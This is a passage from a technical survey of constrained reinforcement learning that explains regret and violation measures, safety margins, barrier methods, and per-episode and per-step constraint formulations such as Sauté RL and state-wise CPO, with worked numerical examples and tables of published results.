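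In the usual "weak" versions of these totals, good episodes cancel bad ones. The best feasible reward in the two-policy example is 7. Policy A earns 3 more than that and exceeds the limit by 15, while B earns 3 less and stays 15 under. An agent that alternates between them has zero regret and zero net violation after every pair of episodes. It meets any bound on these weak totals, even though it keeps breaking the limit in every second episode indefinitely. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* and trace the problem to the oscillation of primal-dual methods, not to loose proofs. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* that a self-driving car cannot compensate for past crashes by driving too cautiously afterwards.

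The strong versions add up only the positive parts, so the alternating agent's violation grows by an average of 7.5 per episode. If this total is at most K^α, at most K^α/ε episodes can use a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit by ε or more. Over a million episodes, with ε = 1 and ignoring constants, a bound of √K allows 1,000 such episodes, while K^0.93 allows about 380,000.

Limiting the positive excess also limits how much reward the agent can gain by violating the constraint. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that a policy can earn more reward than the best feasible policy only if it exceeds the limit, and that the extra reward is at most the best multiplier times the excess. Policy A reaches this maximum, since its extra reward of 3 equals the multiplier of 0.2 times its excess of 15.

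### Bounds without cancellation

In 2020, Yonathan Efroni and colleagues proved √K bounds on strong regret and strong violation for algorithms that solve linear programs, which require a lot of computation for large problems. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could achieve similar bounds.

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues gave a first answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also with √K bounds. Their algorithm uses an augmented Lagrangian and needs a policy that is known to be strictly feasible. It also needs to know that policy's slack, which is the gap between its cost and the limit. For a race car that must stay on the track, driving very slowly would be such a policy. The agent repeats this policy to gather data before it starts to explore. If the slack is small, halving it makes this first phase about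 four times as long. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because finding each new policy means solving a series of planning problems. With the settings in the proof, the bound on the number of these problems grows with the fifth power of the number of episodes.

The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removed the need for a known safe policy, but with a weaker bound of K^0.93 on both totals. Its algorithm damps the oscillation with an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. In tests on a random problem with five states, five actions and a reward that conflicted with the constraint, the standard primal-dual method kept violating the limit throughout. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but not smaller. The damped version settled on a safe policy, but its settings were chosen by experiment because those in the proof took very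 many episodes to bring any benefit. The standard method still scored better on the weak measures.

Stradi and colleagues brought both bounds down to √K with an algorithm that is still efficient. In each episode, the multiplier is zero if an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest slack that any policy has. The higher value is large enough that no policy can gain by exceeding the limit. Because switching between the two values can change the policy abruptly, they combine it with a learning method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The designer has to know ρ in advance.

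These results cover problems with a limited number of states. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) covers problems that are linear in features of each state and action, and obtains √K bounds that depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Its multiplier update adds up only positive estimated violations, so cautious episodes no longer lower the agent's penalty. None of these theorems applies to the deep networks in Safety Gym.

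### Violations with a steady multiplier

Keeping the multiplier from oscillating does not prevent violations, because the agent still has to learn which actions are unsafe. If it knows nothing about an action, it can only learn that the action is unsafe by trying it. Müller and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it has further information.

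Many methods require more than one encounter with a hazard. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO discard each batch of episodes after learning from it, so their networks may gradually forget a hazard that the policy now avoids. Ray and colleagues therefore argue that agents trained this way must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from. They see more promise in agents that store past experience or learn a model of their environment.

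Sampling noise is another cause of violations. Suppose the current policy uses A in 60% of episodes and B in the rest, so its expected cost is 28. In a batch of 30 episodes, as in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison, the average cost will be within the limit of 25 about 17% of the time. The batch then gives the algorithm no signal to reduce the cost, even though the policy violates the constraint. With 200 episodes, this happens in only about one in 400 batches.

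*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) proves that noise sets a lower bound on violations in a simpler setting, where the learner chooses a number in each round. Noisy readings make it hard to distinguish a situation where the learner may choose 1 from one where it may choose only 0, so it risks either losing reward by choosing too low a number or violating the constraint by choosing too high a number. Over a million rounds, a learner that guarantees a regret of at most 1,000 in every such problem must have an expected violation of at least about 1,175σ in some of them, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the violation is never more than a fixed multiple of √T over T rounds, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. The √K bounds for CMDPs are compatible with this result because they leave out logarithmic factors.

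### Why cost critics underestimate

Cost critics, the value networks that estimate future cost, add errors of their own, which tend to make the chosen action look safer than it is. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 12 only when both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8, so the average is 9. With four such actions, the average falls to 8.25.

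The bias then spreads between states, because critics usually learn the value of one state partly from their own estimate for the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead overestimates rewards, because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Underestimated costs are more dangerous because they make unsafe actions look acceptable.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. They compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The predictions were consistently too low across several tasks. The explanation is less certain, because neither algorithm directly picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. It depends on the policy drifting towards actions whose cost the critic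 underestimates.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues correct the bias with a method called MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation). It stores the states where the previous policy incurred a cost and adds an extra cost when the agent comes close to one of them.

1. It compresses the current state with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and finds the ten nearest states in memory.
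2. It gives each of them a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), where l is the distance. An identical state scores 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 scores about 0.09.
3. It adds up the similarities and takes the square root. Ten identical neighbors would give about 3.2, and ten at a distance of 0.1 about 0.95. MICE then normalizes the result.
4. It multiplies the result by a weight β and adds it to the cost from which the critic learns.

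The weight rises when the critic underestimates the costs of sampled episodes and falls when it overestimates them. The weight also shrinks over time, which the convergence proof requires. While it lasts, the extra cost acts as a safety margin around known hazards. In the theory, the extra cost lowers CPO's worst-case cost after an update by its own expected discounted total.

Gao and colleagues added the memory to both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. They ran experiments on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25, ten million steps and six random seeds. On the running tasks, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. On the navigation tasks, MICE had fewer violations than the comparison methods, at similar or higher returns. The paper shows these results as learning curves and gives no totals for any of the measures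 above, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work.

Further tests suggest that it matters where the extra cost is added. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also tried training two cost critics and using the higher prediction, a method adapted from the TD3 algorithm. This reduced but did not eliminate the bias, and controlled costs less well than the memory.

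MICE cannot prevent the first encounter with a hazard, because its memory contains only states that have already caused a cost. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

### Learning with almost no violations

To stay within the limit from the first episode, an agent needs to start with a policy known to be safe. Suppose policy B has a known cost of 10, but the cost of A is unknown. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step, A could cost as much as 1,000. If the agent chooses A at random with probability p, its expected cost stays within 25 as long as 10 + 990p is at most 25, so it can try A in about one episode in 66. Once it has learned that A costs only 40, it can use A half the time. Exploration is slow because the agent has to allow for the worst case, and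 even then only the expected cost is sure to stay within the limit. A single episode with A could still cost as much as 1,000.

The agent can change its behavior in larger steps if it knows how the cost of untried behavior relates to the cost of what it has already tried. This knowledge might come from a model of its environment or a guarantee that costs change smoothly. If driving 1 km/h faster raises a robot's expected cost by at most 2, a robot with a cost of 15 can safely speed up by 5 km/h. After measuring the cost at the new speed, it can work out the next safe increase.

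*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that needs no known safe policy but allows some violations early on. It trains with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it over time. In the two-policy example, a margin of 5 would lower the training limit from 25 to 20. The best reward would fall from 7 to 6, but errors of up to 5 in the expected cost would no longer break the real limit.

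Choosing how fast to relax the limit is difficult. If the margin shrinks faster than the agent's errors, violations return, and if it shrinks too slowly, the agent gives up reward for longer than necessary. Zuo and colleagues make the margin proportional to t^(−1/6) at episode t, apart from a logarithmic factor, so it halves each time the number of episodes grows 64-fold. An entropy bonus and a quadratic term for the multiplier, both of which also fade, keep the policy from oscillating through the margin. With high probability, the positive excess then stays nearly constant, growing at most like a power of log T over T episodes. In exchange, the regret bound rises from √T to T^(5/6).

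The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and at least one strictly feasible policy. The agent doesn't have to know that policy, but the algorithm uses the policy's slack to cap the multiplier. The lower bound for noisy constraints covers problems with arbitrarily little slack, so it does not contradict the result.

A "nearly constant" bound can still be very large. The constant includes an initial period in which the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode. The formula for this period's length contains the ninth power of the number of steps per episode, which is about two million for five steps.

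The experiments used five-step episodes with 20 states and five actions. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious. FlexDOME kept violations near zero, with slightly more regret than an earlier method when the limit was fixed. Removing the bonus and the quadratic term brought the oscillations back. The results support the design, but the margin tested was far smaller than the theorem requires.

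### Simulators and the real world

In a simulator, a collision during training harms no one, so the final policy usually matters most. The other measures still help in judging how far to trust that policy. If half of the recent iterations exceeded the limit, the final policy may meet it only by luck.

When an agent learns in the real world, violations during training do damage. Ray and colleagues expected real-world training to become more common because interactions with people and very complex systems are hard to simulate well enough. The right measure of violations depends on how the harm accumulates. The cost rate is appropriate if every unsafe contact does the same damage. Positive excess is a better fit when damage occurs only above a threshold, as in a power grid. Zuo and colleagues point to the heat and mechanical stress that build up there with repeated violations.

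The paper's other example is automated anesthesia, where even a few severe violations can cause irreversible harm. Positive excess calculated from expected cost is too weak here, because a policy can have an acceptable average cost and still injure a patient. The limit would have to apply to each patient.

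## Why trained policies settle on the limit

Constrained training tends to end with the average cost close to the limit. If the limit reduces the achievable reward at all, the best policy uses all of the permitted cost, so a method that solves the stated problem well ends up at the limit.

### No unused cost at the optimum

Suppose the agent in the two-policy example uses A in 40% of its episodes, for a mean cost of 22 and a mean reward of 6.4. It could earn more by using A slightly more often and still stay within the limit of 25, so 40% is not the best share. The same is true of any other share that gives a mean cost below 25.

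The general rule is called complementary slackness. For the best policy and the best multiplier,

λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0,

so either the multiplier is zero or the cost equals the limit. The rule follows from the zero duality gap. At the best λ, the highest score any policy can reach equals the best feasible reward. The best feasible policy scores its own reward minus λ(J_C − d). If its cost were below the limit and λ were positive, it would score more than the maximum, which is impossible.

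If the agent could get more reward without the limit, the multiplier λ cannot be zero, because at λ = 0 the highest score is the unconstrained reward. λ is then positive and the cost is exactly d. If the limit were 50 instead of 25, A alone would be feasible, λ would be zero and the cost would be 10 units below the limit.

Trained networks often finish close to the limit, though one can still finish below it, for instance because it gets stuck in a poor local optimum. In their 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO tracked the limit almost exactly in the two simpler tasks, Point-Circle and Point-Gather. Policies trained with gradually learned multipliers also end up near the limit. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian finished within 3 units of the limit of 25 on eight of nine tasks.

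### Estimation errors at the limit

Settling on the limit may be dangerous because the optimum leaves no slack and the training algorithm can only estimate a policy's expected cost. The estimate may be too low or too high, so a policy with an estimated cost of 25 will often have a real cost above 25.

In the two-policy example, the average cost of 30 episodes under the even mixture has a standard error of about 2.7, so a policy that averages 25 over 30 episodes could easily have an expected cost of 27. Belouadah and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on nine tasks, and it finished below the limit in five and above it in four. Results also vary between training runs, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with stricter limits.

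Training tends to favor policies whose estimated cost is too low, so the errors may not balance out. The problem is especially serious in offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try out its new policy. *COptiDICE* (2022) shows that limiting the plain cost estimate in this setting can lead to violations once the policy is in use. The method limits an upper bound on the estimate instead.

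However, the argument shows only that violations will be common, not that they will be large. PPO-Lagrangian's four excesses over the limit of 25 were 0.5, 0.8, 1.8 and 5.5 units. Whether they matter depends on what happens just above the limit.

### Stating the limit that is wanted

One reply is that the designer should set the limit at the highest average cost they would accept, because the agent is not required to leave a margin below it. A policy that ends at 25.8 does no harm if 26 is acceptable, but if only 22 is acceptable, the limit should be 22.

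The reply works if the designer knows the right number. Suppose instead that the limit represents the load at which a machine starts to wear out, and that tests leave two equally likely values, 22 and 28. If every violation is equally bad, the best single estimate, 25, is a poor limit for training because it has the same 50% chance of exceeding the true limit as 28 and earns 0.6 less reward. The sensible choices are 22, which earns a reward of 6.4 with no violation, and 28, which earns 7.6 with a 50% chance of a violation. The lower limit is better if a violation is as bad as losing more than 2.4 units of reward.

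Specifying the desired limit therefore means choosing a safety margin that depends on the harm as well as on the best estimate. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) builds this choice into the learning algorithm. The agent has to estimate the threshold itself, and a cautious version of the method trains against a pessimistic estimate. The paper proves bounds on the lost reward and the constraint violation.

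Even if the designer knows that the real limit is exactly 25, they still have to train to a lower limit to allow for errors in the policy's cost.

### What a safety margin costs

Lowering the training limit from 25 to 22 reduces A's share from 50% to 40% and the mean reward from 7 to 6.4. The loss of 0.6 equals the margin of 3 times the multiplier of 0.2. Once the multiplier has settled, multiplying it by a small margin gives the approximate loss in mean reward before any training with that margin.

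A margin of 3 may not be enough. If a batch of 30 episodes averages 22, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the policy's real cost is above 25. With 200 episodes, the chance falls to about one in 500. More data therefore allows a smaller margin. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves both the standard error and the margin needed for the same confidence.

The steeper the return-cost frontier, the more return a policy gives up to keep a margin below the cost limit. In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, the standard multiplier update earned a return of 22.8 on the Goal task at a cost of 25.5, but only 6.6 at a cost of 9.1, a 71% drop in return. On Circle, a similar reduction in cost lowered the return of PID control by only 10%, from 46.1 at a cost of 23.4 to 41.3 at a cost of 4.1.

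For exact solutions, each additional unit of margin reduces the best achievable reward by at least as much as the one before, because that reward is a concave function of the limit. Trained networks do not always follow this pattern, as the uneven Hopper frontier shows, so a designer may need to train at several limits to find out how much reward a large margin would lose.

### Penalties that rise before the limit

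Barrier methods create a margin by making cost more expensive as the policy approaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimization algorithms. With one constraint, their method maximizes

J(π) + log(d − J_C(π))/t,

where t sets how closely the barrier approximates a hard wall. The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. Its slope acts like a multiplier of 1/(t × gap), where the gap is the distance to the limit. With t = 1 and a limit of 25, this multiplier is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 0.2 at 20 and 1 at 24.

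The agent in the two-policy example stops where the multiplier reaches 0.2. This happens at a cost of 20 and a reward of 6 with t = 1, and at a cost of 24.75 and a reward of 6.95 with t = 20. In both cases the loss of reward is 1/t, the largest loss that the theorem by Liu, Ding and Liu allows for a single constraint.

The barrier leaves the smallest gap, 1/(tλ), where the agent has the most to gain from crossing the limit. If extra cost brought ten times as much reward, λ would be 2 and the gap at t = 1 would shrink from 5 to 0.5. The gap also does not depend on how uncertain the cost estimate is.

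In the IPO paper's tests on three simulated robot tasks, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost, although CPO converged faster. A larger t raised both reward and cost and slowed learning further. Later comparisons are less favorable to IPO. It finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks tested by Belouadah and colleagues, with costs as high as 34.7 against a limit of 25. One likely reason is that the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. The method therefore needs a starting policy that meets the limit, and if an update breaks the limit, the formula gives no direction for getting back under it.

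*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses the same barrier to keep the policy inside the limit throughout training. The method has no multiplier to tune and converges to approximately optimal policies. Choosing the step size is difficult because it must be small enough to avoid jumping over the barrier but large enough to make progress.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, argue that ordinary Lagrangian methods act only after a violation. They write that as a policy approaches the limit from below, there is no penalty and no change in the gradient. This is true while the multiplier is zero. But once the multiplier has risen to 0.2, it penalizes every unit of cost equally on both sides of the limit. A plain multiplier does not increase the penalty per unit of cost as the policy nears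 the limit.

Their version of the barrier also works beyond the limit, because it replaces the logarithm with a straight line very close to the limit. The line's slope is τ, a setting that plays the same role as t. With τ = 5, the agent in the two-policy example would settle at a cost of 24 and a reward of 6.8. Above a cost of 24.96, each further unit of cost would add a penalty of 5, which is 25 times the best multiplier. The method also adds a bonus that guides exploration near the limit, but in theory this bonus increases the possible loss of reward.

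The experiments tested the method on four robots with speed limits and set each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. The table gives mean return and mean cost over six seeds for three of the seven methods.

| Robot | Limit | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
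| Ant | 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

The preemptive penalty left 3% to 6% of the permitted cost unused on every robot, while IPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit on three robots. The preemptive penalty also had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. IPO got 2% to 6% more return on Ant and HalfCheetah, but did so by exceeding the limit. Measuring how much return is lost by leaving some of the permitted cost unused would require training the same method with a weaker barrier and comparing the returns.

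The best policy under a fixed barrier is not the best feasible policy. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, therefore let the barrier recede as the policy approaches it. Their algorithm, C3PO, is a simpler version of C-TRPO built on PPO. It steeply penalizes any update predicted to close more than 5% of the remaining gap to the limit. A policy that starts 15 units below the limit needs at least 53 updates to come within 1 unit without a penalty. The margin is temporary, since the policy can reach the limit given enough training. Milosevic et al. argue that a slow approach also makes the policy less likely to get stuck near the limit with a low reward.

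With a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps, C3PO finished at costs between 1.2 and 20.2 on six of eight tasks. On five of those six, its return was 1% to 13% lower than CPO's. On the simulated humanoid, C3PO finished far below the limit, with a cost of 1.2 against CPO's 16.2, and its return was only 3% lower. On the other two tasks, CarButton and PointGoal, its cost was far over the limit, at 53.4 and 37.9.

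### Margins based on confidence bounds

Another approach is to set the margin according to the uncertainty of the estimate. Instead of requiring the average cost of a batch to be within the limit, the designer requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ limit,

where K depends on the desired confidence and shrinks as the number of episodes grows. For 95% confidence in the two-policy example, a batch of 30 episodes would have to average about 20.6, for a reward of 6.1. With 200 episodes, the agent could go up to 23.3 and earn 6.7.

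Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a rule of this kind to train language models. They make the margin larger than the formula gives because training checks the same data many times, so a policy may pass by luck. The finished model must then pass a test on data that training never used. The designer chooses the maximum probability of accepting an unsafe model, such as 5%, and the procedure provably stays within it if the confidence bound is valid. In experiments with three small language models, the method produced safe models with high probability. If the test cannot confirm that a model is safe, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model, even if the model actually meets the limit.

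Theorists use similar margins to rule out violations while the agent is still learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents an algorithm whose policies all stay within the limit on expected cost with high probability. Its total loss of reward over K episodes grows only in proportion to √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm has to solve a large linear program. A primal-dual version needs less computation but violates the limit in early episodes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the agent knows a safe policy and its expected cost in order to achieve zero violation from the first episode.

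Requiring only the final policy to be within the limit is less demanding, but it can still take a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) compares two goals for problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε and fall short of the best reward by up to ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the paper's algorithm trains to a stricter limit and needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit.

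The difference, a factor of (H/ζ)², arises because the margin reduces reward. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the best multiplier can be as high as H/ζ. Keeping the loss in reward to at most ε then requires a margin no larger than εζ/H, and cost estimates accurate enough that their errors stay within that margin. With 1,000 steps and policy B's slack of 15, the factor is about 4,400 in the worst case, where the multiplier is about 67. At the example's multiplier of 0.2, the agent could use a much wider margin and would need far less data.

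A better algorithm cannot remove the need for this extra data in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound for discounted problems, even when the agent can sample any state and action. The closer the safest policy is to the limit, the more data an agent may need to get near the best reward without exceeding it.

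## Limits on the average and limits on every episode

A safety margin lowers the average cost but does not limit the cost of any single episode. With a margin of 3 in the two-policy example, 40% of episodes still have a cost of 40. The designer has to change the type of constraint to limit the cost of each episode.

### From the average to the worst case

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. The list below runs roughly from loosest to strictest and adds one that limits the average cost of the worst episodes. C is the total cost of an episode, c_t is the cost of step t, and ε is a small share such as 10%.

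- Expected cost: E[C] ≤ d. This is the usual CMDP constraint, a limit on the average over episodes.
- Chance constraint: P(C > d) ≤ ε. At most a share ε of episodes may exceed the limit.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): (1/ε) ∫ q(τ) dτ ≤ d, with τ running from 1 − ε to 1. Here q(τ) is the cost that a share τ of episodes do not exceed, so the formula gives the average cost of the worst ε of episodes.
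- Almost-sure limit: P(C ≤ d) = 1. Every episode stays within the limit, apart from events of probability zero.
- State-wise limit: P(c_t ≤ w) = 1 for every t. No single step may cost more than w.

The table applies the first four to the two-policy example, with d = 25 and ε = 10%. The agent chooses A or B at the start of each episode.

| Constraint | Largest share of A | Mean reward | Mean cost |
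|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 50% | 7 | 25 |
| Chance constraint | 10% | 4.6 | 13 |
| CVaR | 5% | 4.3 | 11.5 |
| Almost-sure limit | 0% | 4 | 10 |

Under the CVaR limit, half of the worst 10% of episodes may cost 40 if the other half cost 10, because the average is then 25. If the limit applies to the worst fraction ε of episodes, the agent may use A in a fraction ε/2 of all episodes, for an average reward of 4 + 3ε. When ε is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and the reward is 7. As ε shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost and the reward approaches 4.

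The effect of a state-wise limit depends on how the cost builds up. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, as in Safety Gym, a limit of w = 1 allows both policies, while a limit of w = 0 rules out both, since even B has ten unsafe steps.

A chance constraint is not always stricter than a limit on the average, because it does not limit how far an episode's cost can exceed the threshold. If A cost 1,000 instead of 40, the agent could still use it in 10% of episodes, and the mean cost would be 109. A CVaR limit prevents this. If the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of at most 25, the average over all episodes is also at most 25, and no more than 10% of episodes can exceed 25.

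Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total is equivalent to a state-wise limit that changes during the episode. If the agent has used 20 of its 25 units, the next step may use at most 5.

A designer can enforce a chance constraint by limiting an average, but only by being overcautious. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, so an average of 0.1 guarantees that at least 90% of episodes have none. But if accidents happen in 5% of episodes and last 20 steps each, the average is 1, ten times that limit, even though 95% of episodes are safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost function can make a limit on expected cost imply a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

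### What counts as a hard floor

A floor is hard if it holds in every case it is meant to cover. For a quantity Q that should not fall below f, this means P(Q ≥ f) = 1 for each episode, or the equivalent for each step. Only the almost-sure and state-wise limits meet this standard. A chance constraint allows Q to fall below the floor with up to a stated probability, and a limit on expected cost constrains only the average.

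The difference matters when the average covers different people. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section must complete at least 90% of its trips and serves ten streets equally often. It could meet this requirement by completing every trip to nine streets and none to the tenth, where the houses have steep steps. A separate 90% minimum for each street would help the tenth street's residents, but the robot could then skip one household in ten on every street.

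In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) report similar behavior in a double-pendulum balancing task, designed so that better performance also meant higher cost. Agents trained with CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to pursue performance from some starting positions and low cost from others. The average cost met the limit, but costs varied widely, and some episodes looked like those of an agent with no constraint. The pendulum's motion was deterministic, so randomness in the environment did not cause the variation.

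Some papers also use "state-wise" for a weaker constraint, E[c_t] ≤ w at every step, which limits the average cost across episodes at each step but not the cost in any single episode. If the limit on a robot's grip is 10 newtons, a policy that applies 20 newtons in half of its episodes and none in the rest satisfies this constraint.

### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

To keep every episode within a budget, an agent generally has to know how much it has already spent. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a problem that has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If the agent may cause at most three units of damage, it should go left three times and then right. A memoryless policy can't keep track of the damage, so if it goes left with any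 probability above zero, it will sometimes do so four times. The only safe memoryless policy therefore always goes right, which earns the least. Memoryless policies are sufficient when the limit is on expected cost instead.

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input. The budget z starts at the limit d and shrinks with each cost:

z₀ = d,  z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ_c,

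where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, which makes the update a plain subtraction. While z is zero or more, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty of −n at every step instead. Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget cannot recover and the penalty continues until the episode ends.

The constraint is now part of the environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. If the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite score would also be optimal for the almost-sure problem. Training requires a finite penalty n, which only approximates this. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared at 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

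An agent that knows the budget can also recover lost reward. Suppose A and B accumulate reward and cost at a steady rate, and the agent may switch between them during an episode. It can use A for the first half, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 20, and B for the second half, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 5. Every episode then has a cost of exactly 25 and a reward of 7, which equals the average reward from the coin toss. The almost-sure limit reduces the reward to 4 only if the agent has to use one policy for the whole episode.

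The next table gives results for Car Goal, a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal near a forbidden area. Sootla and colleagues recorded the costs during training and set the budget at 19.88, the average cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent on this task. The 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
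| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO met the limit on average, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more. Sauté had almost no cost, and its score was 3% lower than CPO's. That difference is small compared with the variation in each method's scores, which was about 0.45 or more.

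Even Sauté did not keep every episode within the budget. The 99% quantile of its cost was zero, so at most 1% of episodes had any cost. The overall mean was 0.22, so those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22, which is more than the budget.

The comparison is also weaker evidence against CPO than it appears, because the budget equaled an unconstrained agent's average cost, so a limit on expected cost required almost no change in behavior. Reacher, a robot arm task, is a fairer test because its budget was 10 and the unconstrained agent's average cost was 18.15. CPO reduced the average cost to 9.95, but its 99% quantile was 13.18. Sauté had an average cost of 4.51 and a 99% quantile of 9.12, and its score was less than 1% worse.

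Removing the budget from the policy's input while keeping the penalty made the double-pendulum agent overcautious. It left much of the budget unused and performed worse, because it could not tell how much remained. A policy that sees the budget can also handle a different budget from the one it was trained with. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those values.

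Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. Each additional constraint also adds an input to the policy, so the agent may need more experience.

### Limits at every step

A budget for the whole episode doesn't work well when a single bad step does the damage, as when a robot hits a person. With a separate constraint for each step, a 1,000-step episode has 1,000 constraints. Some methods handle this with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the highest cost of any step in the episode.

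They add the highest cost so far, M, to the state and replace the cost of each step with the amount by which it raises M:

D_t = max(c_t − M_t, 0).

If four steps have costs of 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the highest cost so far increases by 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. These increases add up to 0.5, the highest cost in the episode. Because the maximum is now a sum over steps, an update like CPO's can limit its expected value. The new update also keeps the allowance for worst-case prediction error that CPO drops.

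Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of robots and obstacles, with a cost limit of zero. They averaged each result over two random seeds. For hazards, the cost of a step is how far the robot has entered the forbidden area, and for pillars it is 1 if the robot touches one. The table shows mean return and mean episode cost for four of the combinations.

| Task | CPO | State-wise CPO |
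|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 hazards | 2.64 / 0.29 | 2.58 / 0.14 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 2.57 / 0.55 | 2.54 / 0.01 |
| Ant, 8 hazards | 2.61 / 0.13 | 2.59 / 0.03 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 2.42 / 0.69 | 2.38 / 0.05 |

State-wise CPO cut the cost by half or more on these tasks and lost at most 2.5% of the return. The same policies satisfy both methods' constraints here, because if costs are never negative, an average of zero means zero cost at every step of every episode. The improvement must therefore come from how the methods learn, not from the stricter definition of the constraint. Zhao and colleagues credit the focus on the maximum, but the allowance for prediction error may also have helped, since it acts as a safety margin.

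The theoretical guarantee covers only the expected maximum, so with a limit above zero, the worst step could reach twice the limit in half of the episodes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible in use and strongly recommend adding a separate safety monitor in critical applications.

### Constraining the tail of the cost distribution

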